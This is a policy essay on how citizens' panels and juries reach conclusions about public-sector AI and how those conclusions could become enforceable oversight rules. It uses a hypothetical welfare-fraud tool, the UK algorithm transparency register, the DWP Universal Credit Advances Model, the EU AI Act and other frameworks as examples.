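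In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, survey participants using a slider to trade accuracy against explanation also tended to put accuracy first, even though the researchers had told them that more accurate AI is often less explainable. In 2022 the research company BritainThinks found that British people's demands for transparency and accountability depended on how risky they thought a use of AI was.

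### What the juries' reasoning would mean for the fraud tool

The jurors did not consider welfare, but the reasons they gave would make explanation important there. An applicant who knows why she was flagged can correct a wrong address or explain why she moved four times. The tool's data also describe people's social circumstances, which leaves room for bias. And a caseworker could normally say why she was asking for someone's bank statements.

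The city could not simply copy the juries' question, because overall accuracy is misleading when fraud is rare. Of the city's 10,000 applications, 300 are wrongful, so software that never flagged anybody would be right 97 percent of the time, more often than system C. Setting A classifies 89.7 percent of applications correctly. Setting B classifies 96.6 percent correctly but misses half of the wrongful ones. A panel on the tool would have to say whether it would accept more investigations of honest people or more missed wrongful claims in exchange for a better explanation.

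An explanation is also of little use to an applicant if nobody can act on her reply. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the United States, which used scenarios modelled on those of the English juries. Participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks but too rigid for morally complex ones. They valued "negotiability", the paper's term for the ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around a system. The woman who moved four times needs to know that her moves caused the flag, and she needs a caseworker who is free to accept her reasons for moving.

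### The same words for different demands

Some of the agreement between panels is only in wording, since they meant different things by "transparency." The juries meant giving a person the reasons for a decision about them. The Biometrics Council wanted companies' data practices open to public review. The Swiss assembly focused on labels that would show whether a human or an AI had made something. A city could meet any one of these demands without meeting the other two.

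What people meant by fairness also varied. The Belgian and Swiss panels often meant access, so that nobody would be left behind because they lacked the internet or training. People in the British discussions were more concerned about bias against particular groups. If a city gave every applicant a free AI course, it would improve access but wouldn't reduce this bias.

The panels may disagree about human responsibility. The Belgian members wrote that AI must not make medical decisions by itself and that doctors should take part throughout. The English jurors overwhelmingly chose a system for diagnosing strokes that could give doctors almost no explanation of its results, although some worried that doctors would rely on it too much. These conclusions are hard to compare because the questions were different: nobody told the Belgians that human involvement might reduce accuracy. People who support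 human control in general may accept less of it when they learn about that trade-off.

The Belgian text is itself inconsistent. It calls for a human to make the final decision in medicine, but in war it would accept a decision by a machine if people controlled the data it used and remained responsible for the result. Both positions appear under the heading "human in the loop", a common term for keeping a person involved in an automated process.

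### Why the panels agree

One explanation is that people in different countries share certain values. The best evidence is the Swiss survey, because people answered it before hearing from any experts, so briefings could not have influenced their answers. Ninety percent agreed that an AI system should always tell users that they are dealing with a machine, and only 2 percent disagreed. Seventy percent wanted public authorities to regulate AI strictly. However, only about a tenth of the people invited took part in the survey.

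Panels may also agree because they hear similar things. Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2022), in *Researching Public Trust in Datafication*, argue that experts and facilitators shape a jury's conclusions even when they try to be neutral. They base this on a one-day jury of 12 people that they ran, with two of them as the only expert witnesses and the third as facilitator. They could not measure the effect because they had no second jury with different experts, but their roles gave them an unusually good view of how much the process depended on them.

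The Swiss assembly shows how hard this influence is to rule out. The EPFL AI Center organised and partly funded the assembly, and one of its professors gave the introductory talk. The members later asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of a possible recipient. They rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They may have reached the proposal without being influenced, since 57 percent of those surveyed beforehand already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 percent for technology companies. But an organiser that might benefit from a proposal should let someone else give the opening talk.

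Members in both countries also became more favourable to AI. In Belgium, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. As in Liverpool, the cause is uncertain, though the Belgian organisers tried to limit their own influence by letting members choose the themes and having experts respond to them. Woodruff and colleagues borrowed materials from the English juries, so their study and the juries are weaker evidence of agreement than independent studies would be.

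The last explanation is that the conclusions are too general to divide anyone. The Belgian members approved all nine messages almost unanimously, but they were voting on whether to put each message in the report, and a member could say yes without supporting every sentence. Most of the objections the organisers recorded were to the more specific ideas. One member opposed making polluters pay for AI's environmental costs because it would be hard to tell whether the polluter was the developer or the user.

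Panels can also avoid subjects that might divide them. Davies reports that one Belgian member said at the launch that they had chosen not to explore AI in defence in depth, partly "because as citizens we are against war". Simple messages are also easier to agree on, as well as to communicate, and the Belgian official who coordinated the presidency praised the panel for addressing "a complex subject with simple messages", according to the FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues*.

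General wording probably explains most of the near-unanimity. The English jurors all heard the same evidence, but they split 15 to 13 to 8 on offenders when they had to choose between definite options. Shared values explain why no panel asked for secret systems that nobody answers for. Briefings may have had more effect on how favourably members viewed AI and which topics they considered.

### Which conclusions would decide a case

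A conclusion does not settle a case if an official who accepts it could still choose either option.

| Conclusion | What it would settle in the city | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| No large-scale use of biometrics before there is a law (Biometrics Council) | The city could not yet install facial recognition in all its welfare offices | Whether a trial in one office is "large-scale" |
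| For shortlisting job applicants, prefer the partly explained system (English juries) | Which of the three systems to buy for hiring staff | Which system to buy for detecting fraud |
| People must take part throughout high-risk decisions, not only at the end (Belgium) | The software could not stop a payment by itself | How high a score must be before a caseworker may stop one |
| An author may refuse to let AI use her work (Switzerland) | The city could not train a chatbot on her guide to benefits after she had refused | Whether it must ask her first |
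| An independent body should audit AI for ethical compliance (Switzerland) | Somebody outside the welfare office would have to check the tool | How large a difference between groups would be a breach |
| AI should help people without replacing them (Belgium) | Very little | Whether the city may leave a retired clerk's job unfilled |
| AI should serve human beings (Switzerland) | Nothing | Whether to use the tool at all |

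In the more useful conclusions, the panels state who must do something, or what someone may not do until a condition is met. In Richardson's terms, these conclusions specify a norm instead of repeating it. None of them would help the city choose between settings A and B, but nobody asked these panels about a fraud threshold.

Much of the difference comes from what the organisers asked. The Biometrics Council was asked "what is or isn't OK", which encourages people to set limits, and it set them. Its organisers also kept the full range of ideas from several small groups, and they warn readers not to treat the recommendations as a consensus. The list is therefore more definite, but weaker evidence of what all 50 members wanted. The Belgian organisers asked for a vision rather than recommendations because they feared that technical advice would soon be out of date, and the members produced one.

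### Do panels say anything new?

The Belgian organisers of a citizens' panel on AI concluded in a press release that there was "still some distance" between citizens' concerns and the EU's AI Act (Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, 2024). They gave two main examples, the environment and deepfakes.

Article 1 of the Act includes environmental protection among its aims, so the organisers overstated their case when they said the Act makes no mention of AI's environmental impact. The members complained more carefully that developers take too little account of AI's use of energy and water. They wanted regulators to compare a system's environmental harm with its benefit to society. Regulators could learn from the members' priorities, since they would accept more harm from AI that saves lives than from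 a trivial application.

The panel's members were surprised that the Act treated deepfakes as a low risk and wanted lawmakers to treat them as a high one. Davies reports that people at the launch disagreed about whether the Act already treated some political uses as high risk. Even if the members had misunderstood part of the law, their judgement about how much harm deepfakes do did not depend on knowing the Act's categories. EU negotiators had already agreed the text, so the panel came too late to affect it.

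Neither example has much to do with public-sector AI. The panel came closest in its message on human control. Members knew that the Act already required human oversight, but they still feared losing human contact. The city could comply with Article 14 by having a caseworker review every flag without ever speaking to an applicant. The panel's concern suggests that an applicant might also want to talk to a person before her payment stops. As Davies observed, however, the message does not develop the idea of human contact in depth.

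In a survey cited by Van der Veer and colleagues, 88 percent of 170 doctors preferred AI that could explain itself. This reflects a common professional view that explanation is essential in medicine, but nobody had asked the doctors what they would give up for it. Most jurors in England, who knew the supposed trade-off, disagreed. This was a clearer surprise, since the ICO could not have predicted it from the principle of transparency alone. Van der Veer and colleagues therefore advise against requiring an explanation for every AI decision and suggest different rules for different fields. The jurors could not remove anyone's existing rights, since data protection law already entitles people to information about the logic of fully automated decisions.

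A panel can be useful even when it repeats existing views. The Biometrics Council's broad demands for law and independent oversight were not new, and the UK's biometrics and data protection regulators had already argued that the law was out of date. But officials learned from the Council's 50 members, who had spent 60 hours on the subject, that non-specialists shared the complaint. The ICO later discussed its approach to biometrics with members of the Council, and acknowledged in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the Public* (2023) that this had helped it in "framing what the law expects organisations to do".

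## Turning citizens' conclusions into oversight requirements

Suppose the hypothetical city's panel concludes that "honest applicants should not be treated as suspects". The council publishes the panel's report, but the caseworker still sees the same flags in her queue because nobody has told her, the auditor or the software's supplier to do anything differently.

A principle like this constrains officials only after somebody has turned it into a rule that others can check and enforce. That takes a chain of six links:

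| Link | In the city |
|---|---|
| Principle | Honest applicants should not be treated as suspects |
| Testable criterion | The city investigates at most two honest people for each wrongful claim it finds |
| Evidence required | A quarterly report on every closed investigation and its result |
| Decision rule | The city fails if the ratio is above two in any quarter |
| Responsible person | The head of the welfare office signs the report, and the city's auditor checks it |
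| Consequence of failure | The auditor suspends the tool until the council votes to restart it |

If the city leaves out the decision rule, the auditor can publish a ratio but can't say whether it is too high. If the city leaves out the consequence, the head of the welfare office can report a breach every quarter and carry on as before.

The ratio is about 1.3 with setting B and about 4 with setting A, so a ceiling of two allows setting B and rules out setting A.

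### What can go wrong in the translation

Read literally, the panel's principle forbids the city from investigating any honest person, but the ceiling allows it to investigate 194 of them with setting B. The ceiling fails Richardson's first condition because the city can meet the ceiling while violating the principle. The ceiling is a compromise between the principle and the wish to catch fraud. The panel's members may want that compromise, but officials should ask them before adopting it.

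The ceiling also does not cover how investigators behave. The city could stay below it and still send accusing letters and stop people's rent money. To cover the rest of the principle, the panel would need further criteria, such as requiring that payments continue during an investigation.

The city also has to define who counts as honest. If it counted every mistake on a form as a wrongful claim, its ratio would improve without any applicant being better off. A stricter definition would count a claim as wrongful only when the city has shown that the applicant knew she wasn't entitled to the money, and the time for an appeal has passed. Everyone else whose investigation has closed would count as honest. Some of them will have lied without the city proving it, so the ratio would somewhat overstate the burden on honest applicants.

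Chance also matters because the quarterly numbers are small. If the 10,000 applications arrive evenly over a year, setting B produces about 86 investigations a quarter, of which 37 or 38 find a wrongful claim. Chance alone would put the city in breach in about one quarter out of four with a ceiling of 1.5, and in about one out of 40 with a ceiling of two. Setting A would exceed either ceiling in almost every quarter. A statistician should give the panel these figures for any ceiling it considers, or the city will suspend its tool for no reason and then ignore the rule.

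The ratio also depends on how common fraud is. If the number of wrongful applications fell by half, setting B would find 75 of them and still investigate 197 honest people, so the ratio would rise to 2.6. The city would then have to suspend a tool that worked as well as before. Managers might call this perverse, but there would also be less fraud to justify the intrusion. The panel should say in advance whether it wants the tool suspended in that case.

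Caseworkers who select applications by hand can be unfair too, as Amsterdam's were, so the ceiling should cover all fraud investigations, however the city selects people for them. The head of the welfare office should not hold the power to suspend, because that person is also accountable for the savings the tool was supposed to produce.

### What participants in a UK study asked for

The UK government has incorporated citizens' conclusions about public-sector AI into an official standard, keeping some and changing others. In 2021, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body, worked with BritainThinks on a deliberative study of what public bodies should publish about the algorithms they use. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) describes the study.

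BritainThinks recruited 36 people from across the UK, and 32 completed the study. It aimed for a varied sample rather than a representative one, with equal numbers of people who had high and low trust in institutions. The study ran online because of the pandemic. Over about four weeks, participants joined three 90-minute video discussions in groups of six and did tasks on a web platform in between.

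Participants considered software that scored video interviews for public-sector jobs, software that predicted where police officers would be needed, and cameras that checked whether drivers had paid for parking. They trusted the parking system most, rating it 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.7 for policing and 3.9 for recruitment.

Hardly any participants had known that public bodies used algorithms. After hearing some examples, they wanted a lot of information, but when they imagined coming across it in daily life, they began to ask for something short and clear. They resolved this by dividing the information into two tiers.

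Tier one would cover what the algorithm does, why the public body uses it, and how to ask a question. The public body would give this information to the people affected before or when they encountered the algorithm. Participants suggested a sign at the entrance to the car park, a notice in the job application, and leaflets and radio announcements about policing. Tier two would cover everything else, such as the data, the risks and the companies involved, and would be available to anyone who looked it up or phoned.

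Most participants didn't expect to read tier two unless they had a problem. They still wanted it to exist, partly so that journalists and researchers could study it on their behalf.

The discussions changed what people considered important, which a survey would have missed. When participants ranked nine kinds of information on the web platform, contact details came sixth. When they designed notices together, they moved contact details into tier one. One of them said, "I need to know who to contact if it goes wrong."

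BritainThinks recommended both tiers for uses that people see as risky. For low-stakes uses, it thought tier two would probably be enough.

### What the government adopted

The government published the first version of its Algorithmic Transparency Standard in November 2021. Officials named the two tiers as one of the study's key findings in the Central Digital and Data Office's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021). One of these officials later wrote in the Open Government Partnership's *Strengthening Algorithmic Transparency in the United Kingdom* that "we implemented this recommendation".

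The UK government adopted the participants' two tiers but not the way they had separated them. Participants wanted public bodies to tell people the tier 1 information, while people would have to look for tier 2 themselves. In the government's version, the tiers differ mainly in length and intended reader. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the guidance for public bodies, defines tier 1 as a basic description for the general public, ideally no more than a couple of sentences per answer. Tier 2 contains the details, mainly for journalists, campaign groups and other public bodies. Both tiers go into the same record on the government's website.

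A department can therefore comply by publishing a record, without telling a job applicant that software will score her video. Other rules, including data protection law, may require it to tell her something, but the standard requires only a record, however risky the tool. BritainThinks considered roughly this much enough for low-stakes uses, although the participants themselves had wanted a sign even in the car park.

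The missing half was also more likely to make a difference. BritainThinks warned that just making information available would probably do little for public knowledge or trust, because few people would know to look for it. Five years later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them.

The other steps are mostly in place. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. This includes tools that only score or sort cases for a human to decide, so the city's software would qualify. Each department has a contact who coordinates its records, and each record names the role of the senior official who answers for the tool.

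The last step, enforcement, is missing from the UK's algorithm register. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares it with China's. The UK standard rests on government policy rather than its own statute. No regulator approves the records, and a department that fails to publish one faces no penalty. China's register covers companies that offer AI services to the public, and a company that doesn't register can't launch its service. Because the Chinese system is designed for state control of companies, it is a poor model for citizen oversight of government, but it shows that governments can attach serious consequences to a register.

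### Compliance with the standard in 2026

The standard was voluntary until February 2024, when the government announced that central departments, few of which had used it before, would have to do so. By May 2025 the register held 59 records, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, put the number at 125 in April 2026.

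The growth required outreach to departments as well as a mandate. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to adopt the standard, said in Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom* that teams did not submit their records immediately just because their leaders had agreed to the policy. Her team approached departments in phases and helped them find their own algorithms.

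The government had promised that by the end of 2025 its departments would publish records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March of that year. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that they did. The target didn't cover tools that departments had overlooked or identified after March, or the agencies and other public bodies attached to departments. No outside body has to confirm that a department's list is complete. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, has called for better compliance with the standard, according to Glitch's *UK public sector AI use requires accountability to protect fundamental rights*.

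The standard is recommended but not mandatory for local government in England, although some councils publish records anyway. If the invented city were in England, it could run its fraud tool without listing it in the register.

New legislation could change this, but the government has not committed to any. The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for an AI Bill in September 2026, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government made no commitments by the deadline for its reply. The Government Digital Service's roadmap lists an evaluation of whether the records increase public trust as completed in March 2026, but doesn't give the result.

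Registers outside the UK have these weaknesses too. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in 2020, and an international survey counted 69 registers and similar repositories by 2024. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) groups the recurring criticisms into three problems: which systems get registered, what their entries disclose, and whether registers achieve their goals.

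### The record of a real fraud model

One of the UK records describes a tool similar to the invented city's. Universal Credit is the country's main working-age benefit, and new claimants can ask for an advance to live on until their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to estimate how likely a request is to be fraudulent. An employee reviews the high-risk requests and decides whether to approve them before any money goes out.

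According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published in December 2025, this employee sees no score and isn't told that the model referred the request. The department also mixes in requests from a random control group. This is a clever way to guard against automation bias, because people can't rely too much on a model's output if they don't know it exists. But an employee who doesn't know why she received a request can't notice that the model keeps referring people who have recently moved, so somebody else has to look for patterns like that.

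According to the record, DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion, and estimates that fraud and error in these payments cost between nothing and £60 million. When the model flags a request that an employee then approves, the typical claimant waits one day longer than someone whose request is approved automatically. A panel worried about delay would want this figure. But the department withheld 17 fields under an exemption in freedom of information law, including how often it uses the model, how the model works and what data it was trained on.

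Nobody could use the record to check a ceiling like the city's. DWP reports that the model is around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random sample, but this figure doesn't show how many honest people the model refers. If 3 percent of random requests were fraudulent, about 9 percent of flagged ones would be, and the department would investigate about ten honest people for each fraud. If the starting rate were 1 percent, it would investigate about 32. Both rates are made up, but they show that "three times as effective" is compatible with very different ratios. DWP compares the decisions in the two groups, so it should have the data to publish the ratio.

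A public body that adopts a panel's criterion should decide, before a tool goes live, to publish the figures needed to test whether the tool meets it. Some secrecy about fraud tools is reasonable. The government's guidance lets departments withhold details that would help people cheat, and participants in the 2021 study didn't want police data published. But a count of the honest people referred would do little to help fraudsters avoid being flagged.

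Without an agreed limit, DWP and the campaign group Big Brother Watch reached very different conclusions about the model's fairness. DWP's July 2025 fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, found "minimal concerns" of discrimination or unfair treatment, although the department also decided to retrain the model to reduce differences it had measured. After obtaining internal documents, Big Brother Watch reported in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the model shows consistent and statistically significant bias.

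Both could be right about the numbers, because a difference can be statistically significant, meaning it is unlikely to be due to chance, and still be small. Whether it is too large is a value judgement, and here the department made that judgement about its own model. A panel could have set the limit beforehand, for example that no group of honest claimants may face more than 1.2 times the average risk of a referral. The assessment would then have had to report whether the model met that limit.

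Other overseers consult these records. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK, discussed the fairness assessment with DWP before a decision in August 2026. IMA (2026) also mentions the model's transparency record among the assurances it drew on. In *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) quotes the chair of the Public Accounts Committee as saying the case illustrated why departments must be "upfront and transparent" about machine learning. If watchdogs take reassurance from a record, it matters a good deal that the record omits the number of honest people referred.

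### Which of Liverpool's principles an auditor could use

In the UK study, officials wrote the rules after hearing from citizens, whereas in Liverpool residents themselves wrote principles that organisations then promise to follow. The Civic Data Cooperative published all 11 principles with short explanations. Some would lead to much more change than others.

| Principle | Main demand | What it adds |
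|---|---|---|
| 1. Beneficial | Use data and AI for the good of the community | Too vague to audit |
| 2. Security | Follow data protection law and the Five Safes | Mostly restates the law |
| 3. Accountability | Declare who is responsible for each project | A new duty |
| 4. Transparency | Describe each project in a public register, in plain English | A new duty |
| 5. Inclusivity | Promote fairness, and involve affected communities | Partly vague, with a duty to say who should benefit |
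| 6. Privacy | Always let people opt out of data sharing and AI | A new duty |
| 7. Legality | Obey the law and keep up with changes | Restates the law |
| 8. Trustworthy | Report outcomes in the register, and mark projects that use AI | A new duty |
| 9. Governance | Publish each project's risks and how it reduces them | A new duty, with a possible penalty |
| 10. Balanced Innovation | Innovate, but offset harm to jobs and the environment | Too vague to audit |
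| 11. Oversight | Hold an independent review at least every two years | A new duty |

The charter is more concrete than its headings suggest, because the explanations under them contain most of the new duties. Under "Accountability", for example, organisations must make clear who corrects an algorithm, who monitors it, and whom to contact to challenge its decisions, all of which an auditor could check quickly.

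The first principle is too vague to exclude any project, because none would describe itself as bad for the community. The tenth includes both innovation and protection as goals but does not specify which takes priority. It also includes the line "bureaucracy should not stifle community benefit", which a signatory could cite to justify not updating the register.

The charter's boldest demand is that people should always be able to opt out of data sharing and of AI use. That makes sense for a research project on health records, but in the invented city, people who had lied on their forms would be the first to opt out of the fraud tool. The city could keep the right and still look for fraud by having a caseworker check the applications of people who opt out, or by checking a random share of them, but it couldn't let people opt out of all checks. The residents didn't write exceptions, so each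 signatory has to work out for itself what "always" means, which is the kind of decision the charter was supposed to settle.

Only the ninth principle comes with a penalty. A project that doesn't report its risks could lose the charter's stamp, which shows that it follows the principles. A project that caused serious harm would therefore keep its stamp if it had described the danger in the register. The three organisations that convened the assembly are responsible for the public reporting and for creating the process that oversees it. They are also signatories, so they supervise themselves until an outside review takes place.

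That review must be independent of the signatories and include residents. The charter doesn't specify who appoints the reviewers, who pays them, or what result would count as failure. The reviewers could start by counting how many projects on each signatory's own list are missing from the register.

### The guide for data professionals, and signs of use

The organisers have since added a form for project teams. Civic Data Cooperative's *Liverpool City Region Community Data and AI Charter guide for data professionals* asks teams to answer each question in plain language, preferably in fewer than 150 words. The form supplies much of the evidence that the principles lack. Teams must state who will benefit, how they will check that those people have benefited, and who is most at risk of harm. They must also name who will correct the algorithm, monitor it and train the staff. The guide describes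 reporting to the public register as mandatory.

To fill in the form for the city's tool, the head of the welfare office would have to admit in writing that honest applicants are the people most at risk, and explain how they can appeal.

But no answer on the form counts as a failure, so a team could write "there is no way to appeal" and still complete it correctly. The guide also weakens the opt-out, because teams only have to say whether there are options to refuse, whereas the charter requires them. Teams fill in the form at the start of a project, so their answers mostly describe intentions. To turn the form into an audit tool, the organisers would have to mark some answers as disqualifying and ask the same questions again a year later.

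So far there is little published evidence that the charter has changed anything. The guide is a sign of activity, with thanks to organisations for signing and an invitation for others to join by email, but it names no project that changed its plans because of the charter. The charter dates from 2025, so the first two-yearly review isn't due until 2027. Until then, the simplest way to judge uptake is to check whether the register exists, how many projects it lists, and whether any entry reports a bad outcome.

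### Entry points in European law

A charter binds only those who sign it. For a panel's criteria to apply to everyone else, they must be included in documents that existing laws require. None of these laws obliges a public body to adopt a panel's recommendations, but several require officials to answer certain questions, and a panel could supply the answers.

EU data protection law already requires a public body to carry out an impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Where appropriate, the body must also seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. The city would almost certainly need such an assessment for its fraud tool, so it could include the ceiling in that assessment without waiting for the AI Act.

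The AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment. Under Article 27, public bodies must complete one before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. Like the Act's other high-risk rules, it will not apply to the city until December 2027. The city will have to describe:

- how it will use the tool, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the tool is likely to affect, and what specific harm it could do them;
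- how people will oversee it;
- what the city will do if the harm occurs, including who takes charge and how people can complain.

The panel's chain fits this list well. The ceiling gives a measure of the harm, and suspension is what the city will do if the harm occurs. The city must send the results to the authority that supervises AI systems and update the assessment when circumstances change. But the authority doesn't have to approve the assessment, so a city could fill in the box by writing that it will "monitor the situation".

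According to Recital 96 of the Act, public bodies could, where appropriate, involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations in the assessment and in planning what to do if things go wrong. A recital explains a law but creates no duty by itself, and "could" is weak wording even for a recital. The description also suits stakeholders more than randomly chosen residents, so Amsterdam's Participation Council would fit it better than a citizens' panel, although a city could use both.

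The Act also requires a deployer to suspend a high-risk system, and to inform the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, as the Act defines it, to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act doesn't set a numerical threshold for when a fraud tool presents such a risk. Exceeding the panel's ceiling wouldn't automatically count, because a court might find that investigating four honest people for each wrongful claim is still lawful. But it would at least oblige somebody to consider whether the tool must be suspended. The city can also promise in its policy to suspend the tool earlier than the law requires.

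The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Article 19 comes closer to public deliberation than anything else in these texts. It requires states to seek to ensure that important questions about AI are duly considered through public discussion and consultation, "as appropriate". A government could satisfy this with a web form, and the article has no rule on what should happen to the answers. It also binds only states that have ratified the treaty. The city's residents could use it mainly as an argument, since a government that has accepted the article can't easily dismiss a panel by claiming that AI is none of the public's business.

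The Council of Europe's assessment method, HUDERIA, is more practical but not binding. It starts by analysing the context and risks, which helps to decide whether a system needs a fuller assessment. It then covers stakeholder engagement, an assessment of how severe and likely the harms are, and a plan to prevent or reduce them. People affected by the system can comment on both the harms and the remedies, so a panel could contribute its ceiling while the city is still deciding what counts as severe. The ceiling would be most useful then because the method relies on judgements of severity.

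### Federal guidance in the United States

In the US, Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 sets minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who oversee it and provide a way to appeal. They must also consult end users and the public where appropriate, and use their feedback.

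The memorandum sets a clearer consequence for noncompliance than the European texts do. An agency that can't meet the minimum practices must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The practices require agencies to monitor performance but don't define acceptable performance, so an agency could use a panel's ceiling as one of its measures. However, an agency could argue that its fraud score only prompts a human investigation, so it isn't the "principal basis" for a decision and the system isn't high-impact. The UK policy prevents this argument by including tools that only score or sort cases.

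The memorandum covers federal agencies, so an American city would have to look to state law or write its own policy.

### Contracts and instructions to staff

A city can put a panel's criteria into a contract without any of these laws. In the policy on its transparency standard, the UK government advises public bodies to state in the invitation to tender that suppliers must accept publication. The invented city could go further and require the supplier to hand over the data for the quarterly ratio, let city staff change the threshold themselves, and accept a suspension without charging a fee.

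A city should hold its citizens' panel before it puts an AI system out to tender. If it signs a five-year contract in March and convenes the panel in June, the supplier can refuse to provide the figures the panel needs or ask to be paid for them. If the panel can't meet before the tender, the contract should allow the city to add criteria later at a price agreed in advance.

The last entry point is the caseworker's instructions. Volunteers in the Commission's experiment on discriminatory AI asked for more guidance on when to override it, and the AI Act will require the city to give its overseers training, authority and support. A ceiling doesn't help the caseworker judge the application in front of her, because it applies to hundreds of cases together. If she knew the office was close to its limit, she might dismiss good flags in the last week of the quarter. The ceiling should guide whoever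 sets the threshold, and the panel should give the caseworker separate guidance on individual applications.

For the caseworker, the panel might write: "A change of address alone is not a reason to investigate. Ask the applicant why she moved before you request any documents, and record her answer." A caseworker can follow this even when busy. An auditor can pull 50 files in which the tool gave weight to changes of address and count how many contain an answer.

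## What authority the citizens' conclusions should have

The invented city's panel wants at most two honest people investigated for each wrongful claim found. The head of the welfare office wants to keep setting A, which the city already uses, because it finds more fraud, even though it leads to about four honest people being investigated for each wrongful claim found. Who prevails depends on how much authority the city gave the panel before it met.

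### Four grades of authority

*Advice* is the weakest grade and only requires the city to receive the panel's report. A *duty to reply* requires the welfare office to publicly answer each recommendation, with reasons, by a set date. Under a *presumption*, the ceiling takes effect on a set date unless somebody with the power to reject it does so and publishes adequate reasons. Under a *binding rule*, the ceiling takes effect and neither the office nor the council may set it aside. A *veto* is also binding, but the panel can only use it to forbid something, such as setting A, and not to decide what replaces it.

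| Grade | If the office prefers setting A | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | It keeps setting A | Setting A stays |
| Duty to reply | It keeps setting A and publishes its reasons | Setting A stays, and the office misses a deadline |
| Presumption | It must persuade the council to reject the ceiling | The ceiling takes effect |
| Binding rule | It must give up setting A | The ceiling takes effect |

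A duty to reply and a presumption in favor of the citizens' conclusions both require officials to give reasons for rejecting them. If officials do nothing, the conclusions take effect under a presumption but not under a duty to reply. This difference may matter more than how good the reasons have to be, because forgetting a report takes less effort than refusing it.

Officials can meet a duty to reply by saying very little. The office could write that it takes fairness seriously but must protect public money. That would be true, but it wouldn't explain why four honest people per wrongful claim is an acceptable ratio. American federal agencies face a stricter duty when they make regulations. Green notes that courts reviewing a final rule often consider whether the agency responded to the public's comments. If applicants could ask a court to send back an empty reply, the office would have to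 engage with the panel's argument.

The strength of a presumption depends on which reasons can defeat it. If the welfare office can reject the ceiling for any reason, the presumption is no stronger than a duty to reply. If the office needs a reason that the panel itself would accept, the ceiling is close to binding. The city could avoid both problems by letting only elected politicians, whom residents can remove, overrule the panel's value choice. The welfare office could ask for an exception only because of facts or law that the panel did not have, such as a new court ruling. The council could also reject the ceiling because it disagrees about how much weight to give delays for honest people, but it would have to do so in a recorded vote and answer the panel's reasons.

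A binding rule protects the ceiling from neglect and bad faith, but it also makes the panel's mistakes harder to correct. If the panel had set the ceiling so low that chance alone often suspended the tool, nobody could fix this before another panel met. Lafont's objection that other residents would have to defer blindly to the panel also applies to a binding rule. In many places the council would need new legislation before it could hand a decision to an unelected group. A veto would also leave the old practice in place, as in Amsterdam.

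### The Democracy Levels framework

*Democratic AI is Possible* contains a scale that measures how much decision-making power an authority has handed to a democratic process. The scale is modeled on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars, which also describe a gradual transfer of control.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Equivalent for the fraud tool | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
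| L0 | Nothing | The office chooses the threshold alone | None |
| L1 | Informs | The office convenes a panel when it likes, chooses the question and interprets the answer | Advice, or a duty to reply |
| L2 | Specifies | The panel writes a rule that applies unless someone rejects it by a procedure fixed beforehand | Presumption |
| L3 | Binds | The panel's rule applies if it is feasible, lawful and within the panel's task | Binding rule |
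| L4 | Starts automatically, and binds | A new panel meets whenever the city replaces the software | Binding rule, with a trigger |
| L5 | Governs itself | Residents' bodies, which check one another, decide when panels meet and what they may decide | Beyond all four grades |

Collective Constitutional AI was at L1 because Anthropic decided for itself how to merge and reword the public's statements. It could have been at L2 if the company had set criteria in advance for accepting or rejecting them.

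A decision made at a high level is not necessarily democratic. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether individual posts may stay on the company's platforms, operates at L4, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. The framework therefore also includes criteria for the quality of the process, the authority's ability to hand over power, and public trust. One test of quality is whether a decision is concrete enough to implement. A panel that concludes only that "AI should serve human beings" cannot operate at L2, whatever authority the city offers it, because the city would have no rule to apply.

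The framework does not specify which level each decision should get. *Democratic AI is Possible* suggests that the moral case for handing over power is stronger when a decision burdens other people, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense. The fraud tool clearly meets the first two conditions and probably the third, since a wrong flag can leave someone unable to pay her rent.

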